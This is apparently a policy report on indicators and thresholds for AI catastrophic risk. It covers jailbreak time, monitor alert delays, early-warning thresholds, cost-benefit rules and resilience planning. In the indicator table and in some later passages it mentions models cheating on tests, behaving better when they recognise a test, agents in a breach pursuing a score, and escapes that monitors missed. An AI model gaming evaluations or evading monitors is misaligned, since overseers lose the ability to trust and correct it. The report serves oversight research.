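| Catastrophe | Forecast chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues | Up to two years |

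The evidence for these indicators varies a great deal.

| Indicator | Evidence that it predicts risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | Weak: growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up METR found at Anthropic | Better methods add capability at the same cost |
| Time horizon | Mixed: on OpenAI's real research tasks, agents' horizon was only about two hours | Models cheat, and the test runs out of long tasks |
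| Laboratory uplift | Good in principle, but only nine people completed the core tasks | Newer models appear before the results do |
| Cheating rate | One event: the agents in the July breach were also pursuing a score | Models behave better when they recognise a test |
| Open-weight lag | Reasoning only: users can remove an open model's safeguards | An overall lag can hide a shorter one for a dangerous skill |
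| Jailbreak time | Reasoning only: nobody has linked it to the amount of misuse | The same model's other safeguards may fail in minutes |
| Alert delay | One event: OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have given warning before the breach | Nobody can time a violation that nobody noticed |
| Escapes | One event: smaller violations preceded the breach by six weeks | Developers need not report most of them |
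| Incidents per unit of use | Poor: a news-based count barely tracked California's official collision record | Reporting falls as failures become routine |
| Outbreak forecast | Poor so far: forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, and 5% did | Forecasters disagree 200-fold about the level |

No one has measured how reliably any of the ten indicators predicts catastrophes. A reviewer who wanted a shorter list could drop development cost first, because it is the furthest removed from harm and the time horizon indicator already covers the capabilities that the spending produces.

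The panel leaves out the share of firms that use AI, which measures activity. This share rose across OECD countries from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*. Reviewers still need it as a denominator for incident rates.

### Findings without a numerical goal

Without an agreed goal, reviewers can still report which way each indicator moved, whether capabilities grew faster than safeguards, and what nobody is measuring, but they can't say that the risk is too high.

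A change in a reading should count as a finding only if it is larger than the likely error. The change in METR's time horizon is large enough, since the horizon grows about tenfold a year, while the switch to new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by little more than half. Incidents per unit of use fell by 80% in two years, but under-reporting may explain part of the fall, so the entry should be "fell, cause uncertain". Laboratory uplift and the alert delay have no comparable earlier reading, so this year's values are only a starting point.

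Comparing capabilities with safeguards is harder. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that safeguards are improving but have significant limitations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's chair says that AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block them. His example, the 2025 espionage campaign, shows that safeguards can fail but not how fast either side is improving.

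To test a claim like Bengio's, a reviewer can compare how the factors in expected harm changed over the same period. If attempts double, and those that get past safeguards do 1.5 times as much harm on average, safeguards must cut the share that gets past to a third of its old value just to keep expected harm level:

2 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 1

The panel can't supply these numbers yet. The time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, and the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. These figures don't show that safeguards are outpacing capabilities, because they concern different skills and nobody knows how many attackers a longer search deters.

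Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, made a fairer comparison by testing twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology with a single procedure. They measured what each model knows, how well it resists an automated attacker over several turns, how often it complies, and how usable its dangerous answers are when it does. Across 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in all four model families, resistance diverged between families, and the severity of the answers did not fall. A reviewer could report this without any goal, because it shows that knowledge rose in every family while safeguards did not improve in all of them.

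The scores should be treated with caution because a language model assigned them, and on a 100-point scale it rated resistance 23.8 points and severity 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores only to rank models. The error would affect the trend only if it changed over time, for example by growing as models wrote more polished answers.

Reviewers should report missing measurements as findings, because a government can ask someone to supply them. OpenAI publishes how much work its agents do but not how long people spend checking it. The panel has no figure for the largest single loss from AI each year, although a heavy-tailed risk may show up there first. Reviewers should also record why a value is missing, because the reason affects how soon it could be supplied. A company could publish a figure it already has within weeks, whereas a laboratory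 trial with current models could take more than a year.

### One index or separate readings

Officials often prefer a single index because it is easy to follow. It also makes selective quotation harder, since someone with ten separate indicators can usually find one that moved the way they wanted.

Jin and colleagues publish a profile with separate entries and argue against combining them into a single score, because their measures have no common unit. They measure knowledge in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds that a model answers correctly. They grade resistance and severity using two scoring guides, and report non-compliance as a proportion between 0 and 1.

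There is good reason not to add numbers that have different units, but people can combine them in other ways. Expected damage, for example, is the product of a number of attempts, a probability and a sum of money. Multiplying them makes sense because the path to harm determines how they fit together. Jin and colleagues themselves estimate expected harm from how often a model complies and how severe its answers are.

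An analyst could also remove the units by converting every score to a scale from 0 to 100. The index would still need weights, and the choice of weights can determine which model looks worse. The scores in this table are invented, and higher numbers mean more danger.

| | Knowledge | Weakness of safeguards | Average with equal weights | Average with knowledge counting for one-third | Product divided by 100 |
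|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Model A looks more dangerous with equal weights, but Model B does with either of the other methods. Multiplying the scores is best justified if someone needs both the model's knowledge and a way past its safeguards to do harm. Even then, the 0–100 scores would have to be proportional to the actual probabilities, and nobody has shown that they are.

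An index can also hide which safeguard is blocking requests. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, filters around a model silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests before the model could refuse them. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without those filters. An index that counted every blocked request equally would not distinguish this model from one that refuses requests itself.

A combined index is most useful for several noisy measures of the same thing, such as the four series in Trout and colleagues' incident index. Reviewers should keep measures of different links in the chain separate. They can prevent selective quotation by fixing the set of indicators in advance and publishing every reading at each review, including those that moved the wrong way.

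### When a warning justifies action

An alert threshold should depend on how much the response costs as well as on how likely the catastrophe is. The cost rule is to act when

p > C / L

where p is the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid.

In the worked example of a rare catastrophe, a warning raised the yearly chance from 2% to 14%, and the absence of a warning lowered it to about 0.5%. If a year of stronger defences costs $10 billion and would avoid a loss of $200 billion, C / L is 5%. The 14% chance after a warning is above that threshold, so a government should act on the warning even though six out of seven warnings are false. The table shows the total results over 1,000 such years.

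| Policy | Cost of acting | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Act every year | $10,000 billion | $4,000 billion | −$6,000 billion |
| Act only after a warning | $1,140 billion | $3,200 billion | $2,060 billion |

The indicator is useful here because C / L is 5%, which lies between 0.5% and 14%. If the defences cost $0.5 billion, C / L would be 0.25%, and the government should buy them every year without waiting for a warning. If they cost $40 billion, C / L would be 20%, and even a warning would not justify them.

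L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If the defences stopped 30% of the damage, L would be $60 billion and the threshold would rise to about 17%, so the warning would no longer be enough to justify building them. Defences that take a year to build would prevent no loss if the attack came six months after the warning.

A reviewer can also work out how informative an indicator has to be before anyone should act on it. With t for C / L and b for the base rate,

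required likelihood ratio = (t / (1 − t)) / (b / (1 − b))

For a threshold of 5% and a base rate of 2%, the indicator needs a likelihood ratio of at least about 2.6. The example's indicator has a ratio of 8, well above that minimum. If its ratio fell to 1.5 on new cases, as happened to one of the banking indicators, a warning would not justify the $10 billion.

It makes sense to use cheap responses at low probabilities and reserve expensive ones for high probabilities. In this invented example, each figure is the amount that step adds to the previous one.

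| Step | Added cost | Added loss avoided | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more tests and tell the regulator | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Delay release and strengthen monitoring | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5% |
| Stop developing such models for a year | $50 billion | $90 billion | 56% |

At the base rate of 2%, only the tests are worthwhile. After a warning, the delay is too, but stopping development is not.

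Someone must also decide how many warnings from a panel of ten indicators are enough to justify action. If each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a calm year, and the false alarms are independent, requiring three warnings instead of one cuts the share of calm years with an alert from 65% to 7%. But it also delays action when only one indicator covers the path that is becoming dangerous. A single warning could therefore trigger the less burdensome steps, while the more burdensome ones would require several indicators to agree.

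The cost rule works less well for the largest harms. If the loss were $100 trillion, spending $10 billion to avoid it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, at least a quarter of the estimates for an outbreak were above that figure and at least a quarter were below it, so the rule would justify the spending on some forecasters' estimates but not on others'. It would also justify almost any expense for someone who assumed a large enough loss.

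### Early-warning thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) distinguishes four main kinds of threshold. A training compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and a risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold pairs a dangerous capability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, and is the kind AI companies mainly use in their frameworks. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds to help decide whether to pause development, though Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

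A company that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level will have no time to build the safeguards. An early-warning threshold is therefore lower, and the gap has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards:

warning level = danger level / 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time in months)

Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous, tests its models every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. The warning level should be about 66 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 28 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the company kept the 66-hour warning level after progress sped up to the faster rate, its safeguards could be more than four months late.

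Crossing an early-warning threshold doesn't mean a model is dangerous, as METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models illustrates. A company whose model crosses one should use the remaining time before models become dangerous to prepare, which it can't do if it is still arguing about whether the model crossed the threshold.

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the averages.

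| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Companies should pause if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
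| Companies should disclose publicly that a system has exceeded a threshold | 0.81 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were neutral on average (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically decide if a company may release a system, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. They were much more supportive of an automatic pause at a red line, which depends on what a model can do rather than an estimated probability. But they also agreed that model tests are too limited to make capability thresholds easy to apply (1.21), so it is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a red line.

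Support was weaker among private-sector experts, who would have to comply. When asked whether companies should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5 and the other experts 1.33. On using training compute to select systems for closer examination, they averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79.

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take their survey, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of the invitations went to an OECD network of policy experts. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are. The survey is therefore better evidence about how experts want thresholds to work than about whether thresholds reduce risk.

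### Keeping the panel useful

Once money or permission to release a model depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number. The surveyed experts agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some people in the accompanying public consultation worried particularly about training compute, because developers can find ways to build equally capable models with less of it.

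Reviewers can make gaming harder by pairing each target with a measure that would get worse if someone cheated. A company can raise its refusal rate by refusing harmless requests, so reviewers should also publish the share of harmless requests it refuses. A company judged on its number of near misses may stop looking for them, so reviewers should also check how many planted violations its staff catch. Keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly also makes gaming harder.

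A reviewer needs to start building a test's replacement well before the test saturates. If the best score is 70% and rises by 15 points a year, and a harder test takes 18 months to build, the best score on the old test will be about 93% when the new one is ready. Work on the new test should therefore begin while the best score is still 70%.

When a definition changes, a year of counts under both versions lets reviewers convert one into the other. Suppose a new law widens the definition of an incident, and the overlapping year has 40 incidents under the old rules and 100 under the new ones. If the next year has 120 under the new rules, that is equivalent to about 48 under the old ones:

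120 × 40 / 100 = 48

Incidents have risen by 20%, but someone who compared 120 with 40 would think they had tripled. The conversion becomes less reliable if the types of incident change, so reviewers should repeat the double count every few years.

Missing reports can make an industry look safer. Suppose five developers report that their monitors catch 95%, 92%, 91%, 90% and 60% of planted violations, an average of 85.6%. If the developer with the worst monitor stops reporting, the average rises to 92%. A reviewer can avoid this by giving the range of averages that are possible if the missing value is anywhere from 0% to 100%, which here is 73.6% to 93.6%. The width of that range shows how much the missing report could change the average. Publishing the developer's name also gives it a reason to report next time.

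Reviewers will sometimes need to change a threshold. They should publish the reason and show whether any current model would have exceeded the old value, since a threshold changed just before a model reaches it no longer works as a warning.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers think governments should put less effort into prediction and more into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The Mila guide for policymakers takes this view. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide also recommends that governments preserve their capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy.

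Kapoor and Narayanan, known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, give the most forceful argument for resilience. They argue that restrictions on dangerous AI rely on a single chokepoint, but AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. Rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions only briefly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Keeping those capabilities scarce for longer would require increasingly severe controls on open models and research, and one discovery that made training cheaper could still make those controls ineffective. Resilience relies on defences spread across society that work whichever model an attacker uses.

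Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically, and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years and have become central to defence. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

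The cost rule strengthens this argument. Suppose a programme to patch hospital computers costs $1 billion and prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary cybercrime. The programme is worthwhile whatever the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the government doesn't need an AI risk indicator to justify it.

The precedent of the early internet is less reassuring about how quickly defences improve. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a period, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to more capable AI. They also acknowledge that governments have done little so far to build resilience, which requires early warning systems, among other things. If restrictions gain a few months and the defences take two years, the warning has to come well before the restrictions begin.

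### What resilience planning has to measure

Ordinary threats can justify only the first part of a resilience budget. Beyond that, a government needs measurements to decide how much to spend against AI in particular and which weaknesses to fix first. It also needs a definition of AI resilience. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected the views of more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on one. To a backup team, for example, the term means restoring a system after an AI agent has damaged it, while a governance team may mean having proof to show regulators.

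*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) offers a more measurable account of resilience, dividing it into vulnerability (the conditions that make a society easier to harm), coping capacity (what the society can use immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (the longer-term policies that reduce or prepare for the risk). The table gives some of the paper's suggested indicators.

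| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; ordinary healthcare capacity |
| Coping capacity | How widely people install security patches; available security staff | Stocks of medical countermeasures; emergency response plans |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term emergency planning |

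When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological attacks. But they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they struggled to judge whether Australia was well enough prepared. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can place a country above its neighbours even if all of them are badly prepared. They also found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed data, and much of the other information was out of date.

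Reviewers of resilience therefore face the same lack of a goal as reviewers of risk. One way round this is to compare a defence with the attack it has to stop. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a patch every 30 days, and attackers need 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. When the attack begins, the share of computers still exposed is

0.5^(60/30) = 25%

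If AI cuts the attackers' time to 15 days, the share becomes

0.5^(15/30) ≈ 71%

To bring the share of exposed computers back to 25%, half of the remaining computers would have to receive the patch every 7.5 days instead of every 30. A government can set this target only if someone measures how quickly AI is speeding up attacks. Officials who tracked only the patching rate would see no change while the number of exposed computers almost tripled.
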